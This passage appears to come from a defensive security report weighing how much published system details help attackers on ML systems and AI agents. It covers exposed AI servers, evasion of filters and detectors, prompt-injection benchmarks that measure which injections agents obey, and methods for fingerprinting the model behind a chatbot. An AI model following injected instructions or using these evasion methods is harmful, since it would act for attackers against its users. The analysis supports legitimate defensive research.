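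By late 2026, AI agents can do much of this work. They can read compiled code, write a conversion tool for a particular model and test whether the converted copy gives the same answers as the original. That test lets an agent check its own progress without a specialist. Some commercial models refuse certain work on compiled programs; Anthropic's Fable, for example, refuses to look for vulnerabilities in them. But an attacker can use a different model.

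Encryption still stops casual copying and may delay a determined attacker. The situation has probably changed most for small developers, whose apps were seldom worth a specialist's time. They should now assume that anyone who wants the model in their app can get it.

A developer can avoid this by keeping the model on a server, but the app may still reveal how the model works. In 2021 Kaspersky, an antivirus company, tested one of its own malware detectors that worked this way (AML.CS0014). Software on the user's computer measured features of each file, such as its structure and text, and sent them to a model in the cloud. Kaspersky's researchers took apart the local software to learn which features the model used. They then used the product's verdicts to label a collection of files, trained a proxy model on those files and altered malware until the proxy classified it as safe. Most of the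 altered files also got past the real detector.

The researchers had the cloud model's verdicts but not the model, so the case doesn't show how much knowing the features would have helped on its own. The bank would face the equivalent risk if its phone app calculated the inputs to a fraud model before sending them to the server.

### What servers return to anyone who connects

Server software often provides information that helps other programs use it and engineers find faults. If the bank leaves this information open to the public, an attacker can use it too.

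| Information returned | What it may contain | How it can help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model list | The names and versions of available models | The attacker can choose a proxy or look up published weaknesses |
| Software version | The exact release running on the server | The attacker can check it against lists of known flaws |
| Health check | Whether the service works and which components it depends on | The attacker can confirm that the target is active and learn about connected systems |
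| Response headers | The web server, gateway or hosting company | The attacker can identify software in front of the model |
| Error message | File paths, software libraries or the name of a model supplier | The attacker can work out how the application is built |
| Agent tool list | Each tool's name, purpose and inputs | The attacker can plan what an injected instruction should do |

Many agents get their tool list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. According to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026), the exposed servers were spread across 8,758 internet addresses and required no credentials.

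Companies such as Censys and Shodan scan addresses across the internet, record the replies and let people search them. An attacker can type in the name of a product and get a list of servers that run it, without contacting any of them. Searching the results is passive reconnaissance, even though the scan that produced them was active. The bank might notice the scanning company's visit in its records, but it would not see the attacker's later search.

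A product name is more revealing on a server than in a blog post, which shows only what one company uses. With an index of servers, an attacker can start with a newly published flaw and find many companies running the affected product at once.

The number of servers in these indexes has grown quickly. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reports Censys's finding that 267,915 addresses exposed AI-related software in July 2026, up 63 per cent from 164,088 in October 2025, across 44 products. An earlier preview by Censys (2026) gave higher totals for 43 tools, rising from about 183,000 to more than 294,000. The growth rates are similar, so the trend is more reliable than either exact count.

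Pogorelec's account of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, shows how fast a new product can spread. OpenClaw's first version with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 by 7 April.

The largest product in the study was n8n, which businesses use to connect AI agents to other services. Censys found 113,926 servers running it. Among those that returned a version number, 76.1 per cent ran a release with at least one critical flaw. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) puts the number of affected servers at roughly 77,000. Together, these figures imply that about nine in ten n8n servers revealed their version number to outsiders.

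Sabin also notes that the findings do not show whether attackers could exploit those servers. An owner may have blocked the vulnerable function or applied a fix that leaves the version number unchanged. Even so, an attacker can use the version number to narrow the search to the most promising servers.

### Who reads the replies

*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) provides some evidence of how often people collect this information. A honeypot is a decoy system that records what its visitors do. Lenhard's employer, Vectoral, built the network to collect data for the fraud detection product it sells to companies that provide access to AI models.

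In late October 2026, Vectoral put 14 decoys on the internet. They imitated LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama, three programs for running language models or passing requests to them, and looked as though their owners had left them open by mistake. Over four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and within a week 700 to 1,000 addresses were visiting the decoys each day.

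In 76.5 per cent of the requests, visitors were doing inventory and reconnaissance, asking for model lists, software versions and health checks. These requests came from 9,853 addresses, or 87 per cent of the total. In another 7.5 per cent of requests, visitors searched for passwords, keys and configuration files. Visitors from only about 6 per cent of addresses asked a model to generate anything.

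Many visitors who did use a model appeared to be testing it. They sent it puzzles whose numbers changed each time, which would expose a decoy that gave fixed answers, or asked it to identify itself. One client sent the same sum 6,408 times. Such checks would make sense for someone planning to resell access to the model, a trade Lenhard has also written about.

The study also recorded searches for MCP servers. Lenhard reports 2,161 of these requests in the text, but the table lists 2,161 as the number of addresses. The table is probably right, because it puts the requests at 1.4 per cent of the total, which would be about 6,000.

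These results show that reconnaissance against AI servers is routine, but they are weaker evidence of how many attackers are behind it, because one person can use many addresses and one program can send thousands of requests. Lenhard does not say how much of the inventory traffic came from research scanners such as Censys, which send similar queries for purposes other than attack. All the decoys were open, so the study could not test whether withholding version numbers would have reduced attacks.

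One result suggests that withholding version numbers would have a limited effect. About 6.4 per cent of the requests were exploits or similar attempts aimed at software that the decoys did not run, such as the website system WordPress. The senders either had not checked what was on the server or did not care. An automated attacker can try the same exploit everywhere with little effort, so hiding a version number mainly hinders attackers who choose their targets.

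### After attackers find a server

The most damaging incidents involve servers that let visitors do more than read information. One example is Ray, an open-source framework for running AI work across many computers (AML.CS0023). Ray has no login of its own, so it accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it over the network. According to MITRE, attackers could scan for Ray's control panel, then submit code for the machines to run.

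The security company Oligo found that attackers had been exploiting exposed Ray systems for at least seven months. It saw programs mining cryptocurrency on the victims' machines, and keys for OpenAI, Hugging Face, payment services and cloud accounts that the attackers could reach. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, fixed four other reported flaws but called the lack of a login a design decision, because it intends Ray to run only inside a safe network.

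Keys like these let attackers use an AI service at someone else's expense. Microsoft reported that a group it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources and used them to enter accounts on its Azure OpenAI service. The group then gave others tools to bypass the service's safeguards and produce prohibited images. The security company Sysdig found that other attackers, using stolen cloud credentials, quietly checked which models each account could use before setting up a service to resell access. Attackers therefore continue reconnaissance after they get in, when the organisation's public documents matter much less.

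An exposed server can also let outsiders obtain the model itself. In 2023, researchers at Trend Micro used such search tools to find more than 8,000 misconfigured container registries, which store packaged software and were meant to be private. They found over 1,000 AI models that anyone could download. About 70 per cent of the registries also let outsiders change their contents, so an attacker could have replaced a model as well as studied it.

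Lenhard recorded similar attempts by some visitors to Vectoral's decoys, who tried to replace the model that a decoy was serving. Ollama has functions for creating, copying, deleting and downloading models, and anyone can use them if the owner has not required a login. An attacker who succeeded in replacing the model could alter the instructions that it sends to its tools and, through them, attack users' computers.

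### Hiding a server's identity and requiring a login

An owner can remove the product name and version from a server's replies, or require visitors to log in before they can use it. Both measures limit what a stranger can learn, but only the login requirement keeps strangers from using the server.

If the owner of a Ray system had removed its name from the control panel, fewer attackers might have found it in a search, but anyone who did could still have run code on the machines. A login would have stopped them even if they knew exactly which version was running. It would also have kept the control panel's technical information from strangers, because a server can check credentials before it returns anything else. Hiding the name is therefore a poor substitute for a login, which provides much of the same benefit.

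Logins can fail, however. In January 2026 the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly used Shodan to find hundreds of exposed control panels for ClawdBot, the agent now called OpenClaw (AML.CS0048). Some had no login. On others, O'Reilly could bypass the login because the owners had misconfigured the proxy server that passes traffic to the agent. The panels gave access to configuration files that held keys for Anthropic's models and for messaging services such as Telegram and Slack. O'Reilly also got the agent to disclose its system prompt and run commands.

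In this case a less recognisable panel might have helped, since the search depended on identifying the product. But it would only have delayed an attack, because another scanner could recognise the panel by its layout or responses. Keeping the panel off the public internet would have prevented both the search and the attack.

The case for hiding a version number is strongest when attackers can exploit a flaw in the software without logging in and the owner has not yet installed the fix. An attacker searching for the affected version may skip a server that doesn't show one, but hiding it won't deter an attacker who tries every server. The owner would still need to install the fix, and its engineers would need some way to see which version was running.

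### Scores attached to outputs

A system can also reveal technical information in the data it attaches to its normal output. The best-known example is Proof Pudding, a 2019 attack on an email filter from the security company Proofpoint (MITRE's case AML.CS0008). The filter gave each message several scores and left them in the message's headers, lines of technical information that most mail programs hide.

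Researchers at Silent Break Security noticed the scores and sent many emails through the filter to collect more. They compared the different scores and chose one that seemed to be the filter's safety rating, which usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They then trained a small neural network to predict this score from the words in an email.

The network served as a copy of the filter that the researchers could study offline. They learned which words raised a message's score, such as "calculation", and which lowered it, such as "software". They used these findings to write malicious emails that scored well on the real filter and got past it. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the problem alongside ordinary software flaws, as CVE-2019-20634.

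The scores made the filter easier to copy because they gave the researchers much more information than its final decisions. Two emails that both reach the inbox get the same decision, but scores of 520 and 910 show which one the filter rated safer. The researchers could therefore see the effect of a change in wording even when it did not alter the outcome. MITRE gives no success rate for the final emails and no comparison with an attack that used only the decisions, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

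Proofpoint would have been open to this attack even if it had published nothing about its model. The researchers only needed a way to read messages after the filter had processed them, such as a mailbox it protected.

Besides scores, other details returned with a decision can help an attacker. If the bank's fraud service returned a model version with every decision, a fraudster with access to a shop's payment software could see when the bank had replaced the model, and so know when to retrain their own copy.

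## How much knowledge of the system raises an attacker's success

Hiding a fact about a system protects it only if knowing the fact would make an attack more likely to succeed. Researchers can test this by running the same attack against the same target with and without that knowledge. Three detailed comparisons from 2017 and 2018 cover classifiers. More recent ones cover language models and agents, but each varies only one or two things the attacker knows.

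### Why an attack on one model works on another

A transfer attack works when two models make the same mistakes. An attacker who uses their own fraud detector to disguise a payment looks for the change to the payment that raises the detector's error fastest, a direction called the gradient. If the bank's model learned similar patterns from similar payments, the same change will probably push it towards the same error. The less the two models have in common, the more effort the attacker wastes on changes that don't affect the bank's model.

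Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for this. For small changes to an input, it comes to:

rise in the target's error ≈ ε × S × R

Here ε is the size of the change the attacker can make, and S is the target's sensitivity, or how steeply its error rises in its worst direction. R is the alignment between the proxy and the target, measured as the cosine of the angle between their gradients. An attacker who has the target model gets an R of 1. If the proxy's gradient points 60 degrees away from the target's, R is 0.5 and the attack has half the effect, and at 90 degrees R is 0 and the attack has no effect.

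Knowledge of the target helps attackers raise R, the alignment between their proxy model and the target. Attackers with a poorly aligned proxy can sometimes compensate by making a larger change to the input, so lack of knowledge hinders them most when they can change the input only slightly. The developer can also lower S, the target's sensitivity to input changes, through regularisation, which keeps a model simple during training. This works even if the attacker knows about it.

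A complex proxy's errors can depend heavily on the particular examples it learned from, so an attacker may end up exploiting a quirk that the target doesn't share. Simple proxies therefore produced evasion attacks that transferred better on average, and copying the target's complexity is not always the attacker's best choice.

In one test, Demontis and colleagues attacked models that told handwritten 8s from 9s. The target and the proxy model each learned from 5,900 images, with none in common, and the attacker sent the target no queries. Simple proxies trained on a fifth of the attacker's images worked about as well as those trained on all of them. Demontis and colleagues conclude that an attacker who has a small amount of similar data can fool most of these classifiers with almost no knowledge of the model.

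They assumed, however, that the attacker knew the target's features, the measurements that a model takes as input. Anyone can guess that an image model's features are pixels, but the features of a bank's fraud model are much harder to guess.

Poisoning attacks depended more than evasion attacks on how closely the proxy model matched the target. The best proxies generally had a level of regularisation similar to the target's, so Demontis and colleagues advise a would-be poisoner to find out that setting first. Knowing it would be much less useful for an evasion attack.

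### Features, algorithms and training data

In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when the attacker doesn't know the features. FAIL stands for four things that can limit an attacker: knowledge of the features, the algorithm and the instances (training examples), and leverage, meaning which features the attacker can alter. One of the paper's three attacks altered handwritten digits so that a classifier would misread them. The other two poisoned training data, one to make a malware detector pass a chosen malicious app and the other to make an image classifier mislabel a chosen picture.

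| What the attacker did not know | Evading the digit classifier | Poisoning the malware detector | Poisoning the image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Some of the features | 3–7% | 3–12% | 63–71% |
| Details of the algorithm | 10–20% | 33–35% | 65–67% |
| Some or all of the training data | 18–19% | 21–29% | 62–69% |

The figures are success rates against the real target. For the two poisoning attacks, they include only attempts that had also worked on the attacker's proxy.

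Hiding features reduced the success of the first two attacks the most. In the malware test, an attacker who knew 60 per cent of the features succeeded 12 per cent of the time, and one who knew 20 per cent succeeded 3 per cent of the time. Suciu and colleagues consider secret features the most promising defence for a simple model like the malware detector, and note that security companies already use them. By the same reasoning, the bank may gain more from withholding the list of payment details its fraud model uses than from hiding the type of model.

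No gap in the attacker's knowledge made much difference to the third attack, whose success rate stayed above 60 per cent throughout. Keeping the same information secret can therefore hinder one attack considerably while barely affecting another.

The fully informed attacker in the digit test, who succeeded 80 per cent of the time, had the target model itself. An attacker who had only read a thorough model card would still have to train a copy, which would differ from the original. The fall from 80 per cent to below 20 therefore mostly measures how much having the model helps, and only loosely how much reading about it helps. Suciu and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study in which more than 80 per cent of attacks transferred. They attribute the difference to how the earlier attacker built the training set, which brought the proxy closer to the target.

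Attackers with less knowledge also overestimated their chances. With some features hidden, 67 to 86 per cent of the altered digits fooled the attacker's own proxy, but at most 7 per cent fooled the target. When the proxy had one layer too few, the figures were 99 and 10 per cent. Such an attacker would launch many failed attempts, which a bank that monitors its system might notice. But an attacker who can test a few inputs on the live system would soon discover that the proxy overstates their success.

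Leverage made a large difference to the digit attack. An attacker who could alter 18 per cent of the image succeeded 4 per cent of the time, while one who could alter 62 per cent succeeded 80 per cent of the time. A defender can limit leverage without secrecy. If the bank scores payments partly on records that a fraudster cannot change, such as the age of an account, the protection remains even if everyone knows about it.

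### The value of knowing the model family

Model cards often name the model's architecture. Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, measured how much knowing the architecture helps an attacker. They used 19 public image classifiers from five families, such as ResNet and DenseNet. Models in the same family have a similar design but differ in size. The attacker made nearly invisible changes to photographs so that the target classifier would mislabel them.

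| What the attacker knew | Images the target mislabelled |
|---|---|
| The exact model | 100% |
| The family | 86.2% |
| The family, as inferred from the model's answers | 85.7% |
| Neither, so the attacker prepared images against several families | 82.2% |

Knowing the model family added four percentage points to the attacker's success rate, and having the exact model added almost fourteen more. The models mislabelled about 30 to 40 per cent of the unaltered photographs, so even the least informed attacker caused many additional errors.

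The comparison between the second and third rows matters more to a defender. Withholding the family's name lowered the attacker's success rate by only half a percentage point when the attacker could infer the family from the target's answers. To do so, the attacker needed access to the system and a collection of candidate models to compare it with. Both were easy to arrange in this experiment, which had only five families.

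Transfer was strongest between models of the same family, as expected from the formula. Images prepared against ResNet models fooled another ResNet 87 per cent of the time and a DenseNet 77 per cent of the time. SqueezeNet, a small design, was an exception. Images prepared against other SqueezeNets fooled it 64 per cent of the time, no better than images prepared against ResNets. Images prepared against all five families at once fooled it 70 per cent of the time, so an attacker who knew the target was a SqueezeNet and used only that family would have done worse than one who knew nothing and used all five.

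### Names and tasks in prompt injection

Prompt injection manipulates a model through text, so proxies and gradients matter less. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates offices, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack workspaces in which an AI agent carries out tasks for a user. Some of the emails, files and web pages the agent reads contain an attacker's instructions. The benchmark has 629 test cases, and an attack counts as successful only if the agent performs the attacker's action.

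Their standard injection is written as an important message from the user to the model and gives both their names. To see how much the names matter, they tested it on an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o with the right names, wrong names and no names. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) repeated the comparison on the banking tasks, using injections designed to extract the user's personal data.

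| Names in the injected message | Success in all four settings (2024) | Success in banking (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 12.7% |
| Right user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Right model | 44.8% | 14.3% |
| Both right | 47.7% | 16.8% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |

Knowing both names raised the attack's success rate by 1.9 percentage points in the first study, or about twelve more successes in 629 attempts. In the second study it raised the rate by 4.1 points, which is two or three more successes if that comparison used the same 64 combinations of task and injection as the study's main test. Neither result suggests that an operator gains much by hiding which model an agent runs on, at least against this kind of message.

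A wrong name halved the success rate in the first study but reduced it by only 1.6 points in the second, so it isn't clear how much a bad guess lowers an attacker's chances. An attacker who is unsure can leave the names out, though. The wording of the message mattered more in AgentDojo, where choosing the best of four versions for each task raised success by about ten points.

An attacker might also benefit from knowing what the user will ask the agent to do. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested this with 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals from AgentDojo. One language model wrote injections, a second scored the target's responses, and the first used the scores to improve its next attempts. The paper compared injections that were each optimised for the exact task with a general injection prepared on a sample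 of tasks.

Knowing the exact task made no useful difference. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, injections tailored to the task succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, and general ones succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time. Against GPT-5, the strongest target in the study but no longer a current model, the rates were 4.5 and 4.7 per cent. With general injections, at least one of four attempts against GPT-5 succeeded in 30 per cent of test cases, compared with about 14 per cent with tailored ones.

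Knowing the kind of work an agent does may matter more than knowing its exact task. Hofer and colleagues prepared the general injections on office, banking and Slack tasks, then also tested them on travel bookings, where none worked on GPT-5. Travel tasks were also among the harder ones to attack, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the failure. An operator could hardly hide the kind of work its agent does, since customers need to know what they can use it for.

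### Access, feedback and the attacker's own model

Hofer and colleagues also compared attackers with different access to the target. The white-box attacker used the model's gradients to choose character strings to place around the instruction. The black-box attacker saw only the agent's responses and refined the wording in ordinary language. On Qwen3-4B, the black-box attacker had a success rate of about 45 per cent, compared with about 24 per cent for the white-box attacker. The white-box attack worked about as well when the characters were chosen at random instead of with gradients, which suggests that the attacker gained little from seeing inside the model.

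The white-box attacks did depend on similarity between models. Hofer and colleagues took injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them unchanged on other models. The injections succeeded 22 to 36 per cent of the time on larger Qwen models, up to 7.7 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2 per cent on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For this type of attack, knowing that a product runs on a particular open model family would be a real advantage.

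Attacks written in ordinary language seem to carry over more easily. *AgentVigil* (2025) describes an automated search that needs no knowledge of the agent's internals. It varies the wording of injections and keeps the promising ones. The search reached success rates of 71 per cent on an agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini and 70 per cent on one based on GPT-4o, nearly double those of the benchmarks' own attacks. The resulting injections also worked 67 per cent of the time on a Gemini model that was not used in the search.

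These black-box attackers had no inside information, but they could watch how the agent responded. *CoER* (2026) measures the value of that feedback, using an attacker model trained to write injections against the open model Qwen3.5-9B. With the full context and a history of earlier attempts, the attacker succeeded in 38.75 per cent of 1,187 cases. Without the history or any record of what the agent did, it succeeded in about 29.6 per cent. This drop of about nine percentage points is more than twice the gain from knowing names in either earlier test, though the success rate of an attacker designed to work without feedback might have declined less.

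The quality of the attacker's tools can matter even more. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of the smaller GPT-5-mini to write general injections, success rose from 10.7 to 45.2 per cent against Qwen3-4B and from 0.4 to 4.7 per cent against GPT-5. The attackers had the same knowledge of the target in both conditions. Publishing less would not prevent this kind of gain, and attackers now have access to much stronger models than GPT-5.

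None of these comparisons isolates how much an attacker gains from knowing an agent's system prompt, tool list, retrieval source or safety filter. Hofer and colleagues followed Kerckhoffs's principle and gave every attacker the prompt format and the tools. Researchers regard knowledge of tools as a distinct advantage. *DefenseComposer* (2026), for example, tests defences against several families of injection, including one that names an available tool and supplies its arguments.

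Knowing an agent's tool names may help an attacker less than one might expect, because the agent already has its tool definitions in its context when it reads the injected text. Hofer and colleagues point out that an injection can steer the model to use this information without containing it. An attacker who wants the agent to send an email can ask for one in plain words and leave the agent to find the right tool. The attacker still benefits from knowing that the agent can send email.

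Knowledge matters more for some other attacks on agents. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classes prompt injection and tool abuse as possible with black-box access, but says that persistent backdoors and precise manipulation of a model's reasoning often require partial or full access. These are judgements about feasibility, not measured success rates.

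### What real attackers use

Attackers in laboratory experiments often know more than real attackers would. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed practitioners and found that organisations often restricted access to their models and training data, while much academic research assumes that the attacker has both. Many organisations therefore already withhold what helped attackers most in the experiments on classifiers, but they still have to decide how much to say about their systems publicly.

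Real attackers may also have little use for the methods that benefit most from inside knowledge. The best-known statement of this view is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's team could not find anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack.

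*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that watch network traffic for intruders. Outsiders normally cannot query these systems, and an attacker cannot freely change the traffic's features because they constrain one another. The most practical attacks are changes to the traffic that require neither knowledge of the model nor access to it.

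This evidence could miss attacks that used gradients. Attackers compute gradients on their own computers, so the victim sees only the finished input, which investigators could easily mistake for the product of trial and error. An attacker also doesn't need gradients to benefit from a proxy. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. That method requires something to test the changes on, and a good proxy is sufficient.

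Real attackers also use public information to choose whom to attack. A server's version number, for example, helps them find targets but does not strengthen the exploit. The experiments above cannot measure this use because they give every attacker the target in advance.

Suppose an injected message can take over any agent built with a certain framework, and 5 companies out of 100 use that framework. An attacker who doesn't know which ones can send the message to all 100 and take over five agents. An attacker who has learned from the companies' engineering blogs which ones use it can send five messages and take over the same five agents. This knowledge raises the success rate per message from 5 to 100 per cent but doesn't change the number of victims.

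Hiding the framework therefore helps most when each attempt takes a lot of work or is risky, such as when the attacker has to write a convincing email by hand or expects the first failure to raise an alarm. It helps little against programs that try every target they can find, like some that the honeypots recorded. AI agents are making tailored attempts easier too, which reduces the protection companies get from being hard to identify as targets.

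Knowing which model a system uses can also help an attacker choose an attack. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes an automated system for testing agents that keeps a file on each injection strategy. Each file lists the models on which the strategy has worked, the models on which it probably would work, and the models to which it has not been shown to transfer. An attacker who had such files and knew the target's model could skip the strategies that are unlikely to succeed.

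Hofer and colleagues' results show why knowing the model would save an attacker effort. Messages that claimed authority over the agent often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt, while GPT-5 mostly ignored them but was vulnerable to injections that fitted in with the user's task. An attacker who knew the model could start with the right approach instead of using extra attempts to find it. How much protection those extra attempts give depends on how many the operator allows before someone notices.

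## What attackers can find out by querying the system

A language model's answers can reveal which model it is, even if the organisation using it leaves the name out of every document. Models differ in vocabulary, in layout and in how they refuse requests. An attacker with only an ordinary customer's access can send the service queries and compare its answers with those of known models, a technique called fingerprinting. Other queries can recover a hidden system prompt or, through some programming interfaces, the size of part of the model.

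### Fixed probes

*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) showed that eight fixed queries are often enough to identify a model. A good query draws different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever instructions and settings the operator has chosen. Questions about the model itself work well. So do harmful requests, because models word their refusals differently. Controversial questions and text that mixes languages also help.

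Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Several open models in the study gave their name as ChatGPT, usually because their developers had trained them on text from OpenAI's models. But a consistent wrong answer can still help an attacker. A small version of Microsoft's Phi-3 gave its name as GPT-4, while a larger version gave its family name correctly, so an attacker could tell the two apart by asking.

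Pasquini and colleagues interpreted the answers using an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its content and style. A small neural network then used these lists to pick the most likely model. They trained the network on simulated applications built from 42 model versions, with varied system prompts, levels of randomness and retrieval methods, and tested it on settings not used in training. It identified the correct version 95.3 per cent of the time with all eight queries and about 90 per cent with three.

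New models come out constantly, so another version of the tool lets users add a model by recording its answers, without retraining the network. This version correctly identified models it had not been trained on 81.2 per cent of the time.

Attackers can often identify a model without choosing their queries carefully. In *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) trained a program by trial and error to pick queries from a pool of 50. The best three it found identified the model in 93.89 per cent of 180 attempts across nine small open models, against 82.22 per cent for three queries picked at random. Eight of the 21 extra successes came from a single model, SmolLM2, so an attacker choosing at random would have done nearly as well on most of the models. The test was fairly easy, though, because it had few candidates and did not vary the system prompt.

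### Questions that suit the service

Fixed probes work much less well on a chatbot that has a long system prompt and refuses to discuss anything outside its subject, as a bank's might. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, tested LLMmap on 12 models, each under 18 system prompts. LLMmap identified the right model 36.6 per cent of the time when it had 27 candidates and its reference answers came from models with a general system prompt. Its accuracy was 57.4 per cent with only 12 candidates and reference answers collected under many system prompts.

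Their own method, AdaptPrint, has four stages. In the first, a language model writes a question that a genuine customer might ask. The question should lead most models through the same line of reasoning but leave room for differences in wording. For the bank, it might be about how to choose between two savings accounts for a customer with particular needs. Answers would vary too much if the question were a request for a poem, and too little if it were a simple factual one.

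In the second stage, the attacker gathers the candidate models and runs them all with the same neutral system prompt and low randomness, so that differences between their answers come mainly from the models themselves.

The third stage compares the target with the candidates in three ways:

- In direct probing, every candidate answers the question that the target answered.
- In continuation probing, every candidate receives the first part of the target's answer and continues it. The attacker repeats this from three different points and compares each continuation with what the target wrote.
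- In follow-up probing, a language model writes a second question based on the target's answer. The target and the candidates all answer it with the earlier exchange in view.

The second and third comparisons use the target's own answer because it already reflects the hidden system prompt, so it gives a candidate some of the same context. In a small test of four models, Li and colleagues also found that text is generally more predictable to the model that wrote it than to other models.

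In the last stage, the attacker scores how closely each candidate's answers resemble the target's. Half of the score measures similarity of meaning, using an embedding model. The other half measures shared wording, by dividing the number of short word sequences found in both answers by the number found in either. The attacker guesses that the target is the candidate with the highest total.

Each initial question requires two queries to the target. With three questions (six queries), AdaptPrint identified the right model in 80.6 per cent of the 216 tests. The right model was among its top three choices 90.3 per cent of the time and among its top five 92.1 per cent of the time. With only one question, its first choice was right between 56 and 66 per cent of the time. Identifying one target cost about four US cents.

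The best earlier method in the comparison, from Shao, Chen and colleagues' *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), changes a few words in a query and measures how the answer shifts. It reached only 48.1 per cent, partly because its programming questions did not suit many of the services.

AdaptPrint often failed on a Xiaomi model whose very long answers lowered the score for shared wording. A service that sends different queries to different models could also confuse it. The candidates included no Claude model and no OpenAI model from the GPT-5 or GPT-6 series, so the results may not apply to services that run on those models. An attacker could add them as candidates with a few queries.

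The target may also be a model that is not on the attacker's list, so Li and colleagues accept a match only if it beats the second-best candidate by a set margin. A wider margin rejects more unknown models but also more correct matches.

Fine-tuning makes a model harder to trace to its parent. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap ranked the right parent first for 5 of 22 models and in the top three for 11. AdaptPrint did better on a smaller test, identifying the parent of two fine-tuned Llama models in 8 of 12 trials. Fine-tuning therefore gives a bank that adapts an open model some protection, but not enough to rely on.

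### How much of the secret is left

Information theory offers a way to express how much of a secret survives fingerprinting. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the bank's chatbot could be any of 27 models with equal probability, hiding the name withholds:

log₂(27) ≈ 4.75 bits

This means that an attacker would need nearly five well-chosen yes-or-no questions to find the model.

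Fano's inequality gives an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains after the attacker makes a guess. If the guess is wrong with probability e, and there are N candidates, then:

remaining uncertainty ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(N − 1)

The first term, h(e), is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. Its formula is −e log₂(e) − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). AdaptPrint was right 80.6 per cent of the time, so e is 0.194 and h(e) is about 0.71 bits. This is less than one bit because the guess is much more likely to be right than wrong.

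The second term covers wrong guesses. When the guess is wrong, the true model is one of the other 26, which leaves at most log₂(26), or 4.70 bits, of uncertainty. Guesses are wrong 19.4 per cent of the time, so this term adds 0.194 × 4.70, or about 0.91 bits. The total is 1.62 bits.

Six queries would therefore remove at least 3.1 of the original 4.75 bits, leaving the attacker no more uncertain than someone choosing among three equally likely models. The remaining uncertainty is probably lower, because a wrong guess is more likely to be a model similar to the right one than a random model. Taking the top-three and top-five results into account lowers the upper limit on the remaining uncertainty to about 1.4 bits.

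The calculation assumes that AdaptPrint would be equally accurate for all 27 candidates, although only 12 of them served as targets. It also assumes that the attacker considers every candidate equally likely at the start. A real attacker would expect a popular model, so hiding the name would initially withhold less than 4.75 bits.

### Hiding the fingerprint

An operator can instruct a model to give a false name, but this only misleads attackers who ask the model directly what it is. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse situation, in which defenders try to identify the model behind an attacking agent. Their decoy services required agents to write short texts, such as a record of a change, before giving them credentials. The method picked the right model from 15 candidates about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false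 name, the agents' writing still helped to identify the model, although the names no longer did.

Another defence is to block the answers that reveal the most. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini and colleagues tested a filter that looked for model names, company names and common refusal phrases. It replaced any answer containing them with either a fixed refusal or an answer from another model. Each type of replacement cut fingerprinting accuracy by more than half.

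An attacker could recover most of that accuracy by switching to other kinds of query. Pasquini and colleagues also tried sets of 30 everyday prompts, such as requests to summarise a paragraph, and reached about 90 per cent accuracy. A filter could hardly block such prompts without making the service useless.

Filters that keep a chatbot on topic have the same limitation. In tests by Li and colleagues, one such filter flagged 133 of 144 uses of LLMmap's queries but only 3 of 54 questions from AdaptPrint. It would stop an attacker who runs a standard tool but not one who asks on-topic questions, such as asking a bank's chatbot about banking.

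Kurian and colleagues tried a more general defence, in which a second model rewords each answer before the user sees it. This cut LLMmap's accuracy from 90–100 per cent to 5–45 per cent, depending on the model. Average accuracy was 24.4 per cent with the best of seven sets of instructions for the second model.

The reworded answers stayed close to the originals in meaning, with an average similarity of about 0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical. That score doesn't rule out small but serious errors, such as a changed interest rate. Rewording also loses the exact wording, which would be a problem for program code or legal text. The operator has to run a second model for every answer, which adds cost and delay.

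The defence also worked against the three queries that Kurian and colleagues optimised. But they report no test against an attacker who retrains the classifier on reworded answers, as a determined attacker would. They also warn that repeated attempts may reveal a pattern, since the true model could still come up more often than any other. The low accuracy figures therefore measure the defence only against an attacker who isn't expecting it.

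### A weak model that passes as a strong one

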